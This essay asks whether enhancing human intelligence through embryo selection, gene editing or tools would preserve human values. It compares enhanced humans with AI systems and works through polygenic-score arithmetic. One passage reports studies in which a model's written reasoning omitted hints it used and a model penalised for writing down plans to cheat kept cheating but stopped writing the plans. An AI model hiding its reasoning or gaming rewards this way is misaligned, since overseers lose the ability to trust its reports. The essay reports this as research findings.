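# Whether human enhancement with tools and genetic modification can preserve human values while increasing capability

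## What enhancement, capability and value drift mean

Human enhancement means raising a person's abilities above what they would otherwise be, whether with tools or by changing the body or the genome. Most enhancements don't change people's aims. A carpenter who swaps a handsaw for a power saw still wants to build the same house. But an enhancement that greatly increases ability or acts directly on the brain may also change what a person wants, and a society of such people may become one that none of them would have chosen.

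Some of the current interest in this question comes from arguments about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that today's researchers are nowhere near solving the AI alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue what people want. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's companion site, describes one possible way forward, which is to shut down frontier AI development, enhance a large number of researchers to a step or two above the level of Albert Einstein or John von Neumann, and then give them years or decades to work on the problem. Another page on the site, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, invites biotech researchers, investors and policymakers to get in touch.

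The plan works only if the enhanced researchers still care about what other people care about. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they would, provided they start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work inside well-designed institutions. Their reason is that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that machines do not. Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, thinks enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI systems. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on methods of raising human intelligence, favours the plan. Writing as tsvibt in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he adds that almost everyone whose thinking on extinction risk he somewhat trusts seems to agree, though this is a fairly small group.

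Parents can already buy a weak version of the technology. The company Nucleus Genomics offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits including height and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (December 2026).

### Capability and values

Capability is how much a person or group can bring about, for good or ill. A chemist's training, for example, enables her to make both medicines and poisons. tsvibt believes that empowering people is generally good, but he lists exceptions, including the people who sold cigarettes and leaded petrol. With more power, they could have sold more of these products.

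Human intelligence amplification is any method of making living or future people substantially more intelligent. A hypothetical pill that made an average student brilliant would count. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt has in mind gains of 30 or 50 IQ points. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems for which thinking is the bottleneck. This includes wisdom, good judgement and empathy, but not kindness, agreeableness or conscientiousness. He concedes that in practice "intelligence" will mean IQ, because IQ is fairly easy to measure and traits that can't be measured are hard to increase. His definition therefore excludes kindness, and relying on IQ largely excludes wisdom as well, because there is no test for it. People would have to find out whether either trait survives enhancement.

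Values are what a person or society cares about and acts on, including motives, moral beliefs and shared norms. A nurse who stays after her shift because a patient is frightened shows one of her values, even if she has never put it into words. Values differ from beliefs about facts, although an observer can easily confuse the two. A voter who stops supporting a housing policy after learning that it raises rents may care about tenants as much as before.

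Value drift is a change in values that those who held the earlier values would not endorse. For example, if a doctor entered medicine to treat the poor but twenty years later cares mostly about his income, his values have drifted if his younger self would have been dismayed. Some writers use the term more loosely. LessWrong's *value drift*, an entry on a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, applies it to changes in the goals of a person or an AI system, often in ways that nobody originally intended. This definition also includes many of the ordinary changes in values that come with growing up.

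The risk of value drift depends on the method of enhancement. In the 2024 survey *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt rates the risk highest for brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. He argues that the brain structures below the cortex carry much of what a person values, and that they are harder to model accurately because they are more varied than the cortex. Engineers would fill gaps in the model with whatever seemed to work, so the emulation might think well but have distorted or alien values. He thinks the other methods he surveys are safer in this respect because they start with a normal human brain and modify it.

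### IQ, genes and embryos

Most proposals for large gains in intelligence rely on genetics, where the usual unit of spread in a trait is the standard deviation (SD). On an IQ scale the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points, so a person who scores 130 is two SDs above average, higher than about 98 people in every 100. tsvibt wants many people at seven SDs above average, which would be an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, roughly one person in a billion reaches six SDs and one in a trillion reaches seven, so about eight people alive today would be at six and probably nobody at seven. These odds assume the curve holds far beyond the range in which psychologists have enough people to check it. They show how rare such a mind would be but give little idea of what it would be like.

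A polygenic score is a number that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Each person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. Researchers estimate the effect of one copy from large studies, multiply it by the number of copies and sum the results:

score = (effect₁ × copies₁) + (effect₂ × copies₂) + …

If a score used only two variants, worth +0.2 and −0.1 per copy, a person with two copies of the first and one of the second would score 0.3. Real scores use far more variants. When the trait is a disease, the score is called a polygenic risk score. *Polygenic Risk Score (PRS)*, a definition from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, stresses that the calculation uses only genomic information, not a person's environment.

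The predictions are imprecise. tsvibt cites a score that explains a little over 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of that share, about 0.35, so people one SD above the mean on the score will on average be about a third of an SD, or five points, above the mean in IQ. Among people with identical scores, IQ would still have an SD of about 14 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

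Embryo selection means using genetic test results to choose which embryo to implant after in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A couple with five embryos might implant the one with the lowest genetic risk score for heart disease. *PEStimate*, a 2026 paper on predicting the effects of such choices, lists diabetes, several cancers and schizophrenia among the conditions that companies now screen for. Some tests also cover educational attainment. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, reports that fertility clinics do not offer such screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready.

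Selection determines which of several possible children will be born without changing anyone's DNA, whereas gene editing rewrites the DNA of a cell. Either can have side effects on other traits through genetic correlation, the degree to which the same genetic variants influence two traits. Many variants that make people taller also make them heavier, so parents who selected for height would tend to have heavier children too. If variants that raise intelligence also influence how cooperative a person is, for example, selecting for intelligence will shift cooperativeness even if nobody intends it.

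### Tools and changes to biology

Philosophers mostly use "enhancement" in a narrower sense, for biomedical interventions that improve people beyond what health requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025). Whether an intervention counts depends on its use. Surgery that strengthens a cyclist's ankle is treatment after an injury, but enhancement if she only wants to win races. Electronic tools, training and new social practices fall outside the term, although the article says they raise moral concerns of their own. *Human Enhancement* also describes trade-offs as unavoidable, because biomedical enhancements improve particular traits rather than whole persons. More altruism, for instance, might weaken the skills a person needs to survive.

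Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, distinguish full enhancements, which alter how a person functions, from useful tools. A calculator helps someone multiply correctly, but it does the arithmetic for her and doesn't improve her mathematical ability. Since many uses of AI may resemble the calculator, they propose a wider category, "intellectual augmentation", for anything that improves decisions or mental performance, whether or not it changes the person. This category would include both a brain implant that stimulated the user's attention and a headset that merely alerted her when her mind wandered. They acknowledge that the extended mind thesis may challenge their distinction. It holds that a notebook or device can be a real part of its user's mind, which would make the line between tool and person much less clear.

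The broad sense of enhancement is more useful for a question about values, because tools raise capability too, and sometimes by more. tsvibt dismisses software aids, including language models, as too weak to matter, but is judging how far they deepen a person's own insight. Capability in the sense above covers both that insight and how much the person can get done using the software.

The distinction between tools and biology does bear on values, because it affects how easily people can undo a mistake. A user who dislikes what an app is doing to her can delete it, and most drugs wear off, but an implant may need surgery to remove. An embryo's genome stays with the resulting person for life, and half of it passes to each of that person's children. Mistakes would also come to light slowly. Millidge estimates that about twenty years would pass between creating a genetically enhanced child and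 measuring how that child turned out. The child also cannot consent, as tsvibt accepts, whereas an adult who tries a tool or a drug can.

People can usually stop using a tool, but not always. An office worker cannot give up email on her own while all her colleagues rely on it, and a person who stops using a tool may keep the habits she formed by using it.

### Three ways of losing values

The most familiar worry is that enhancement may change what a person already values. Suppose a programmer takes a drug that lets her concentrate for fourteen hours a day, but after a year it has made her stop caring whether she sees her friends. This worry applies to drugs, implants and gene editing in adults, who already have values to lose. It does not strictly apply to embryo selection, because a child born from a selected embryo had no earlier values.

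Selection can change the mix of values in a population without changing any individual's values. If ambitious parents take up embryo selection much more often than others do, a growing share of the most capable people in the next generation will have grown up in ambitious homes. tsvibt treats this as a real risk of his own programme. He suggests that early users of intelligence amplification might be unusually reckless or willing to break norms, and might raise their children accordingly. People who go without it could also change if they lose faith that they have any say in the future. Culture may matter more than genes here. Millidge holds that the abstract moral values people most want to keep are primarily cultural, passed on through language and upbringing. If he is right, a population could lose its values within a few generations without any genetic change, because its most influential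 people taught their children different ones.

New capability can also do harm while everybody's values stay the same. The concept of social equilibrium explains how. It is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing course alone, even if everyone would prefer another pattern. When the front rows stand up at a concert, everyone behind has to stand to see, and they all end up less comfortable with no better view. Suppose every crew in a bay catches as much as it can, and the fish survive only because the boats cannot find the last shoals. If the crews then buy sonar, the bay will be empty within a few seasons. They still want there to be fish for their grandchildren, but a captain who holds back on her own only leaves more for the others. Nuclear weapons may be an example of the same problem on a far larger scale.

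People in the bay lost the fish even though nobody stopped caring about them. On a strict reading of the definition, human values survive such an episode intact, but few people who want to preserve those values would be satisfied with a world that still held them and could no longer act on them. tsvibt's more general worry is that a fast rise in intelligence could outrun whatever ability societies now have to restrain dangerous technologies, because that ability has adapted to present conditions. He compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

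Detecting these losses requires different kinds of evidence. A clinical trial could detect the programmer's indifference to her friends if researchers asked about it. It would not show which parents take up embryo selection, and a psychologist who tested every captain in the bay before and after the sonar arrived would find no change.

### Two meanings of "preserve"

Preserving values can mean keeping present values fixed. This reading is easier to test, because researchers can ask people the same questions before and after an enhancement and count any difference as a loss. But it is hard to defend as an ideal. If people had adopted this standard in 1700, when slavery was legal across much of the world, the moral change that led to abolition would have counted as a loss.

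The alternative is to allow only changes that people would endorse after careful thought and with good information. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, relies on this reading when it separates development that should happen from development that is merely likely. If something that cared only about making tiny molecular squiggles replaced human society, that would not show that humanity had valued squiggles all along. It might show this if people chose squiggles after thinking hard, learning more and becoming better versions of themselves. On this reading, moral enhancement, which means deliberately changing people's biology or psychology so that they behave more morally, need not be a loss. For example, a violent man who asks for a drug to calm his temper is changing his values in a direction he already endorses.

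It is hard to decide whose endorsement counts. The programmer who no longer misses her friends may be content with her new priorities, so asking her afterwards settles little. Asking her beforehand is better and fits the definition of value drift, but a person of ordinary intelligence may be unable to follow the reasons that would move a much more intelligent successor. Small steps help because people at each stage can still understand the next one. But a long series of steps, each acceptable to the person who takes it, can still lead to a result that the person at the start would have rejected. With embryo selection, there is no earlier self to consult. The parents have to decide for the child, within any limits their society sets, and parents and societies already disagree about which values are worth passing on.

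## Arguments over whether enhanced humans would keep human values

Nobody has yet raised a child engineered to be far more intelligent than anyone alive, so disagreements about what such a child would grow up to value rest mostly on argument. Much of that argument is comparative, with tsvibt and Millidge both asking whether humanity should trust its future to enhanced people or to AI systems. Knowing how many enhanced people would turn out well would not settle that question, because AI systems could be easier or harder to align.

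### Starting with a human

A reader of tsvibt's 2024 survey of amplification methods objected that nobody knows how to make a mind, human or machine, much more intelligent while keeping its preferences stable. In reply, tsvibt agreed that amplification puts values at risk, but thought that modifying a human has large advantages over building an AI from scratch.

The main advantage is that enhancement starts with a human. An enhanced person would still have had a childhood, and would still have a stomach, human sensations and built-in empathy. The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help people learn which actions are worth repeating, would still influence what the person wanted. He thinks adding genetic variants that favour intelligence would leave most of this unchanged.

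He also points to physical limits. A person has one pair of hands, one voice, and a brain that has to fit inside a skull, and can perhaps attend to slightly more than one thing at a time. People can change their habits of thought, but they can't rewire their own neurons at will, while an AI system with access to its own code might be able to rewrite itself. These limits reduce the harm that one bad person could do alone, but they do little to make bad people rarer. The worst political leaders of the twentieth century did their harm through other people, and an exceptionally intelligent person might be exceptionally good at recruiting followers.

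He also argues that researchers could raise intelligence gradually, by adding a few more variants, transplanted neurons or electrical connections each time, whereas AI developers don't know which adjustment will produce a sudden jump. He adds that researchers could watch how people turned out. If some variants made people sociopathic, parents could select against them, though he finds this distasteful and would want them to do it weakly and with great care.

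Enhancing embryos gradually and waiting for results at each step would take a very long time. Suppose each cohort of children gains about two SDs on the one before, and researchers wait twenty years to see how each cohort turns out before creating the next. They would create the first children at seven SDs after sixty years, and would know what those children were like as adults after eighty. tsvibt assumes that humanity has some decades. Skipping the waits would save time, but researchers would lose most of what they were supposed to learn from the small steps.

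*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* argues that an entity's values depend fairly smoothly on its structure, so a small change in structure produces a small change in values. It concludes that because humanity's present values are pretty good, a somewhat modified humanity would still have pretty good values, while an AI might not, because it differs from humanity far more.

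The argument from similarity depends mostly on the assumption of smoothness, which can fail. In the discussion under tsvibt's survey, another participant described experiments in which researchers made the neural stem cells of mice divide more often than usual. The mice grew bigger but highly disordered brains, and became unusually aggressive and antisocial for a social species. That intervention was crude, and the participant thought that subtler adjustments to many genes would keep a growing brain orderly. Choosing only among variants that healthy people already carry would be milder still. The argument from similarity is therefore fairly convincing for small changes of this kind, but becomes less so as the changes grow.

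It also guarantees less than it may seem to. The essay describes a scenario in which enhanced humans build an enormous dome for themselves and kill everyone outside it, and calls this very bad but "still a human future". Most people who ask whether enhanced humans would keep human values would call that outcome a failure.

Because he worries about large changes, tsvibt stops at about seven SDs. He thinks managing advanced AI safely will require solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the time available, but that many people at seven SDs could. Humans can already reach six SDs, so seven would stretch ordinary human development only a little further. When the other participant suggested giving people the best known version of every intelligence-related variant, he guessed that this would go quite badly. At fifteen SDs he would expect something more like the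 mice. The problems he lists include difficult births, poor blood flow, brain cancer and a brain too tightly packed to clear its own waste.

The methods he thinks feasible wouldn't raise IQ by seven SDs with today's knowledge. He calculates that ten SDs of selection on a polygenic score like the current one would raise IQ by about 3.3 SDs, because the score's correlation with IQ is only about one third. A child who would otherwise have been average would have an IQ of about 150, a level that roughly one person in 2,300 already reaches. The argument from similarity is much stronger at that level than at seven SDs.

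Brain emulation, which he rates worst for value drift, lacks most of the advantages on his list. An emulation has no skull to limit its size, and its operators could speed it up or run many copies at once. They also could not reach it by making small changes to a normal person, because they would have to build a working mind before they could adjust anything. He repeatedly describes the numbers in his ratings table as made up, so the ratings are only one person's judgement.

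### Millidge's comparison with AI

tsvibt has since listed reasons why amplification might make the danger from AI worse. Millidge's objection is more basic, since he doubts that anyone could rely on the enhanced people themselves. He has a much bigger programme in mind than most supporters do. At roughly $100,000 per child, he estimates, a trillion dollars would pay for 10 million enhanced children a year, which is about the number of births in China. Society would soon depend on their decisions.

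Yudkowsky and Soares have only a team of modestly enhanced researchers in mind. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they concede that people could reasonably worry about such a team seizing power, but expect the problem to be manageable. Part of the disagreement is therefore about scale, because safeguards that work for a few hundred closely watched researchers may not work for ten million new people every year.

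Millidge first argues that humans are already badly aligned. They have strong drives for survival, power, pleasure and status, which often conflict with the general good. Clever sociopaths plan betrayals and coups, and can behave well for as long as it suits them. Wealth and power corrupt people who began with decent values. All of this is true, but *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* points out that most people would not kill anyone in normal circumstances, and that most think it wrong to rob others of what they need to live.

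Both descriptions fit people today, and the disagreement is over how extra intelligence would change them. In a comment on the essay, tsvibt guessed that more intelligent people are, if anything, slightly less inclined to seek power, and said he had never heard a scientific or statistical argument for the opposite. Even if he is right about the average, Millidge's point about corruption would still apply, because an enhanced person would probably end up with more power than most people, however her genes affected her character.

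The claim that developers can read an AI's thoughts needs qualifying. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and nobody can get a comparable transcript from a person. When a model reasons in internal numerical codes, Millidge expects researchers to decode them, for example by feeding them to a copy of the model and asking it to explain them. Brain scans have recovered only rudimentary images and words, and the person in the scanner always knows they are being scanned.

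However, a transcript is useful only if it matches what the model is actually doing. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic planted hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI researchers found that year that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans. As of 2026, Millidge's claim holds in a weaker form. Developers can inspect much more of a model's reasoning than of a person's, but they can't assume that what they read is complete. Parents, teachers and colleagues can't read a person's mind, but they have long experience of judging human character from behaviour.

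Developers can also pause a model, restore an earlier version or retrain it, which is a real difference from humans. Millidge asks what society would do if a tenth of the enhanced children grew up to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. It could hardly execute them or imprison them all for life. But restoring an earlier version of an AI doesn't undo harm the current version has already done, and it doesn't help once somebody has stolen a copy.

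Copying AI models can work for or against safety. A developer who gets one model right can copy it a million times, while every enhanced child has to turn out well separately. But any flaw in the model spreads to every copy. Suppose each new mind has a 10 per cent chance of having bad values. Ten copies of one AI would have a 10 per cent chance of all being bad and a 90 per cent chance of all being good. Ten people whose characters varied independently would have about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one bad person, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of having a bad majority.

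The copies are the better bet if one bad actor can ruin everything, but the people are better if the other nine can stop her. Another commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* is optimistic and would happily hand the future to about ten enhanced clones of the commenter, each edited differently so that they didn't all share a flaw. In practice the children wouldn't vary independently, because clinics would probably use the same few genetic studies to choose variants. A mistake in those studies would affect all the children in the same direction.

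Millidge's strongest points are that experiments would take twenty years and that nobody has data on extreme intelligence. On a bell curve, a study of half a million people would include about sixteen at four standard deviations (SDs) above average and, most likely, nobody at six. Geneticists have measured some side effects of intelligence-related variants in the ordinary range, but predicting how those variants affect kindness at seven SDs requires assuming that the same pattern continues. Millidge compares this to the way AI developers can't predict what a much larger model will be able to do.

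The slow pace also lets people put more thought into each step and gives governments time to pass laws. Millidge expects wide use of the technology to be 15 to 30 years away, and accepts that the first enhanced children would give society another 10 to 20 years of warning. Some problems would show up well before adulthood. For example, parents would notice if a six-year-old enjoyed hurting other children, though they couldn't observe how she handled power until she had some.

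### Biology or culture

Much of the dispute is about where values come from. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most intelligent humans share the basic prosocial motives of everyone else, and expect modest enhancement to preserve those motives because it preserves the brain's architecture. Millidge thinks that innate human motives are largely selfish, and that societies teach their members to be generous and fair, often against their inclinations, because societies need cooperation to survive. He adds that language models, which have no bodies or childhoods, have learned contemporary morality well enough to apply it to somewhat new cases.

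That last piece of evidence shows that much of the content of human morality is available in text. It is weaker evidence about what makes people act morally, since a sociopath can also explain why stealing is wrong. But biology can't fully explain human values either. Opinion about slavery reversed in much of the world within a few generations, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Even tsvibt's list of what determines human values begins with childhood, when most people absorb their culture.

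If values are mainly biological, whether an enhancement preserves them depends mostly on which parts of the brain it affects. Genetic variants that improved memory might be fairly safe, while variants that altered the emotional systems could change what a child cared about, even if her parents raised her kindly. Good schools and institutions could restrain such a person but might never give her the motives she lacked.

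If values are mainly cultural, an enhanced child in an ordinary family should pick up that family's values much as her siblings do. Humans would then lack the special advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for them, but they wouldn't be at a disadvantage, because enhanced children could learn morality from other people just as Millidge says language models learn it from text. This protection would last only while enhanced people kept learning from everyone else. Separating the most gifted children in an academy would be a bad idea, because they might develop their own culture. Millidge also observes that people often reject what authorities teach them once they recognise it as propaganda. A brilliant child would presumably recognise propaganda sooner, even when what it taught was sound.

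The two explanations also interact, because people need certain inborn traits to absorb a culture at all. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, imagines parents who make their child largely indifferent to social disapproval, perhaps thinking of this as giving her confidence. Disapproval is one of the main ways children learn that other people matter, so a small biological change could cut the child off from much of her moral education.

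### Algernon's law

Evolutionary theory gives a separate reason to suspect that greater intelligence has hidden drawbacks. *What is Algernon’s Law?* gives Yudkowsky's original wording of the principle: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The name comes from *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's story about a laboratory mouse whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. If intelligence helped people survive and have children, and a simple genetic change could have increased it without drawbacks, that change should already have spread. A change that hasn't spread probably has a drawback, or else evolution had no way of reaching it.

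In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) treat the principle as a question to ask about any proposed enhancement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" One of several kinds of good answer they describe is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and 60 per cent in newborns. This was a heavy burden when food was scarce, and the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head. With plentiful food and caesarean sections, a brain that is somewhat larger or uses more energy might now be only a small disadvantage.

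Another possibility is that evolution couldn't produce the trait, or hasn't had time to. A variant that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 copies of the gene to half of them. At 25 years per generation, this is 230,000 years, roughly the age of the human species. tsvibt adds that natural selection can remove harmful mutations only up to a point, and that people could select against them more strongly. Removing these mutations is the most reassuring way to raise intelligence, because they may have no hidden benefit to lose.

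Bostrom and colleagues also point out that people don't share evolution's standard of success. Humans didn't evolve voluntary control over their fertility, since it wouldn't have increased their number of descendants, but people are glad to have contraceptives. By the same reasoning, someone might accept a genetic variant that raised intelligence and reduced fertility. However, the two standards often overlap. Parents' devotion to their children helps the children survive and is also among the things people value most, so a variant that raised intelligence but weakened that devotion would be a loss by both standards.

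Evolution may also have shaped the mix of personalities in a population. According to a theory mentioned in the paper, sociopathy has stayed at a stable level in humans because exploiting others works well only while exploiters are rare. If so, embryo selection could unintentionally upset the balance.

The blogger bhauth suggested in 2023 that value drift might be what limits human intelligence. One way to explain the idea is that genes can't directly give people the goal of having many descendants. Instead, they give people hunger, lust, love of children and concern for status, which usually led to descendants in ancestral conditions. A more intelligent animal can find more ways to satisfy these drives without having descendants. Past a certain point, further intelligence would reduce the number of descendants, and selection for it would stop. Raising intelligence artificially past that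 point, without also strengthening whatever keeps motives stable, would probably produce people with unusual aims.

Strong alternatives to the hypothesis are that scarce food, dangerous births and the slow spread of new variants could explain the limits on human intelligence without any drift in values. Drift in the hypothesis is also measured against reproduction, so a nun who gives up having a family to care for the sick would count as having drifted a long way. Most people don't mean reproduction when they talk about human values.

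If this argument is right, unusual motives should be more common among more intelligent people, which researchers could test. One commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* proposed looking at puberty, when many new desires appear, to see whether it changes highly intelligent people in stranger ways than it changes others. Such a study could provide some evidence about people two or three standard deviations above average in intelligence, but little about people seven standard deviations above.

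### Drift or progress

If researchers found that enhanced people had different values, they would still have to decide whether the change was a loss. In a well-known example from Yudkowsky, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he expects that he would then commit murders, and he judges that future by his current values. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, extends the point to any agent that chooses actions for their consequences and understands what changing itself would do. By default, such an agent will want to keep its current goals.

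The effects of an enhancement would rarely be so clear in advance. Suppose a different pill would let Gandhi prevent 200 murders instead of 100, but had a 5 per cent chance of turning him into a killer. Counting only lives, he should take it if he would expect to kill fewer than 1,800 people as a killer, since 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 1,800 = 100. If the chance were 20 per cent, the limit would fall to 300. Gandhi doesn't know which figure is right, and a pill that made him better at preventing murders might also make him better at committing them. Arbital accounts for this difficulty by distinguishing between wanting to keep one's preferences and having the skill to do so. People considering enhancement want to keep their preferences but have very little of that skill.

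Gandhi's approval after taking the original pill would prove no more than the programmer's contentment once she no longer missed her friends. Fekete sees the same problem in neuroscaping, his term for deliberately shaping brain activity to meet chosen criteria. An engineer would need a model of the brain, a way to influence it and a criterion of success, but the treatment may change the person who supplies the criterion. Someone who asks for relief from grief might come to care less about the person who died. If she is content afterwards, her contentment is "part of the outcome to be judged, not an independent audit".

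Fekete thinks giving the earlier self a veto doesn't work either, because it would rule out changes that people deliberately seek. The earlier self may also be a poor judge. A toddler can't say whether raising a family or doing research is worthwhile, and more information wouldn't help much, because the toddler lacks the experience to understand it. An ordinary adult may be no better placed to judge the life of a radically enhanced adult.

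He also does not assume that direct stimulation of the brain must destroy an animal's other motives. Rats in some experiments neglected food to stimulate their own brains, but only when the experimenters restricted them to limited daily sessions. When they had continuous access to both, they stopped depriving themselves of food, so their behavior depended on how the choices were arranged as well as on the stimulation.

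Fekete is chief science officer of brain.space, which develops technology for measuring brain activity, and he favours going ahead with enhancement. He accepts that the same techniques could give one person patience and another immunity to remorse. He proposes that governments regulate what people do, including threats and preparations for harm, and leave their inner lives alone. This would protect people with unusual but harmless minds. It would be less reassuring if someone with no remorse were also far more capable than the officials watching her, because by the time they had grounds to act, it might be too late.

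Approval is even weaker evidence when it comes from someone whose parents selected her as an embryo. If they selected for unusual compliance, she would probably grow up happy to be compliant. In a comment on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, tsvibt gives this sort of choice as a reason to be more cautious about personality than about intelligence. Parents may not understand what a very disagreeable child would be like, and a state might want obedient citizens. Personality is also harder to measure. He would probably still allow adjustments within the normal human range.

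He claims that one advantage of human enhancement is that people could see which variants produce sociopaths and select against them. This is in some tension with his own view, because it is selection on personality, which he trusts less than selection on intelligence. A critic of human enhancement also suggested that parents might not want exceptionally kind children, because such children would make them feel bad about themselves.

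The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that people who fully understood radical enhancement would choose to stay much as they are. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) explains and criticises his case. Agar supports moderate enhancement, which takes people to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. He rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed or Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years. He thinks humans are right to value some experiences and ways of living even if these would mean nothing to another species, and that a radically enhanced person might stop valuing them. People who no longer aged, for example, might become terrified of accidents or lose their attachment to those they now love. They might still be glad they chose enhancement, but they would be judging that choice by different values.

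The seven-SD target is close to Agar's dividing line. If six SDs is already possible, seven might count as moderate, though a population with many such people would be unlike any that has existed. Fifteen SDs would clearly be radical.

Blackford doubts that there is a single set of human values for enhancement to threaten. Many people dislike the limits of human life and would gladly escape them. Most people also don't want their values to stay fixed forever. They become parents, soldiers or doctors knowing that they will come to care about different things. But someone who wants to be a doctor can watch doctors at work and ask them about their lives, whereas nobody has met a radically enhanced person. Blackford compares radical enhancement to setting off on an adventure without knowing what one will find, using a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. He therefore wants people to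 try moderate enhancement first and stop at intervals to assess the results, and he insists that they should not weaken the mutual empathy that holds societies together.

Those who take stock will need a way to tell progress from drift, and history doesn't offer an easy one. Blackford remarks that if earlier generations had foreseen modern values, they might have blocked changes that now seem good, such as the loosening of many sexual taboos. Millidge treats the same history as a warning, because most past societies would regard today's values as a massive regression, and people now approve of them just as a changed Gandhi would approve of his pill.

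One difference is that some of these changes came about partly through argument. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery by appealing to the rule that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Christian slaveholders professed the same rule, so they could at least have followed the argument. The pill would change Gandhi's values without any argument. A society could therefore ask enhanced people to justify their new values in terms that everyone else accepts.

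This test would work reasonably well between people a few IQ points apart. With a much larger gap, listeners would have trouble telling good reasons they couldn't follow from bad reasons that a very persuasive person made sound convincing.

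## Genetic studies: what selecting for intelligence gains and what else it changes

Whether enhanced people could explain their values to everyone else would depend partly on how much more intelligent they were. Embryo selection, the only genetic method on sale in 2026, should raise a child's IQ by roughly four to seven points compared with picking an embryo at random. A similar calculation can estimate how far selection would shift traits closer to a person's values, such as aggression or respect for authority. Repeated selection and gene editing could in principle raise intelligence much more, but nobody has used either for this purpose in humans, and the predicted gains go far beyond the range of people geneticists have studied.

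### The gain from choosing an embryo

Suppose a couple has ten embryos and implants the one with the highest polygenic score for intelligence. The embryos are siblings, so their scores differ less than those of unrelated people. Each parent passes on a random half of his or her genes, and this shuffling produces about half of the genetic variance in a population. Differences between families account for the rest. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, bases its calculations on this fact. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance, so the SD of scores among one couple's embryos is 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the SD in the population.

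If someone draws ten values at random from a bell curve, the largest will on average be 1.54 SDs above the mean. Statisticians write this as E[max of 10]. The best of ten embryos will therefore score about 1.54 × 0.71 = 1.09 population SDs above the couple's average. For each SD of the score, IQ rises on average by r SDs, where r is the correlation between the score and IQ, and one SD of IQ is 15 points. For n embryos, this gives:

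gain = E[max of n] × r × 15/√2

The score that tsvibt cites explains about 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, so its correlation with IQ (r) is about 0.35. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then give an expected gain of about 5.7 points over the couple's own average embryo. If a couple's children would average an IQ of 110, the chosen child's expected IQ would be about 116, or about 96 if the average were 90.

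Scores predict less well between siblings, because a score based on studies of unrelated people partly reflects family circumstances. Parents who carry variants linked to long schooling may also have more money and live near better schools, and their children get both the variants and the advantages. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the score can't help anyone choose between them. Lee and Morris (2025) explain how geneticists remove it in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so a study that controls for the parents' scores works much like a randomised experiment. One large study of this kind found that the score's effect on IQ was about 80 per cent as large as in a simple comparison of unrelated people. This would reduce the gain from 5.7 points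 to about 4.5.

Scores for education lose more of their predictive power among siblings. Emily Merchant writes in an article from UC Davis that the latest one explains about 15 per cent of the variance in schooling among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5 per cent among siblings. If a score for intelligence weakened in the same proportion, selecting among ten embryos would gain a little over three IQ points.

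| Embryos | E[max of n] | Gain if the score explains 12% of variance | The same score, 20% weaker between siblings | Gain if the score explains 19% between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 points | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 11.6 |

These figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child, which often doesn't happen. If half of all transfers failed and the couple tried embryos from the highest score to the lowest until one succeeded, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 5.7 points to about 4.1.

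The figures are also averages, and individual children will vary widely around them. With a score that explains 19 per cent of the variance between siblings, the higher-scoring of two embryos would have the higher IQ about 64 per cent of the time. Ordinary brothers and sisters differ by about 12 points on average, which is more than any of these gains from ten embryos. The couple could also have had any of these children without selection, so whatever values a selected child grows up to hold, they might have had a child like her anyway.

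### What the companies claim

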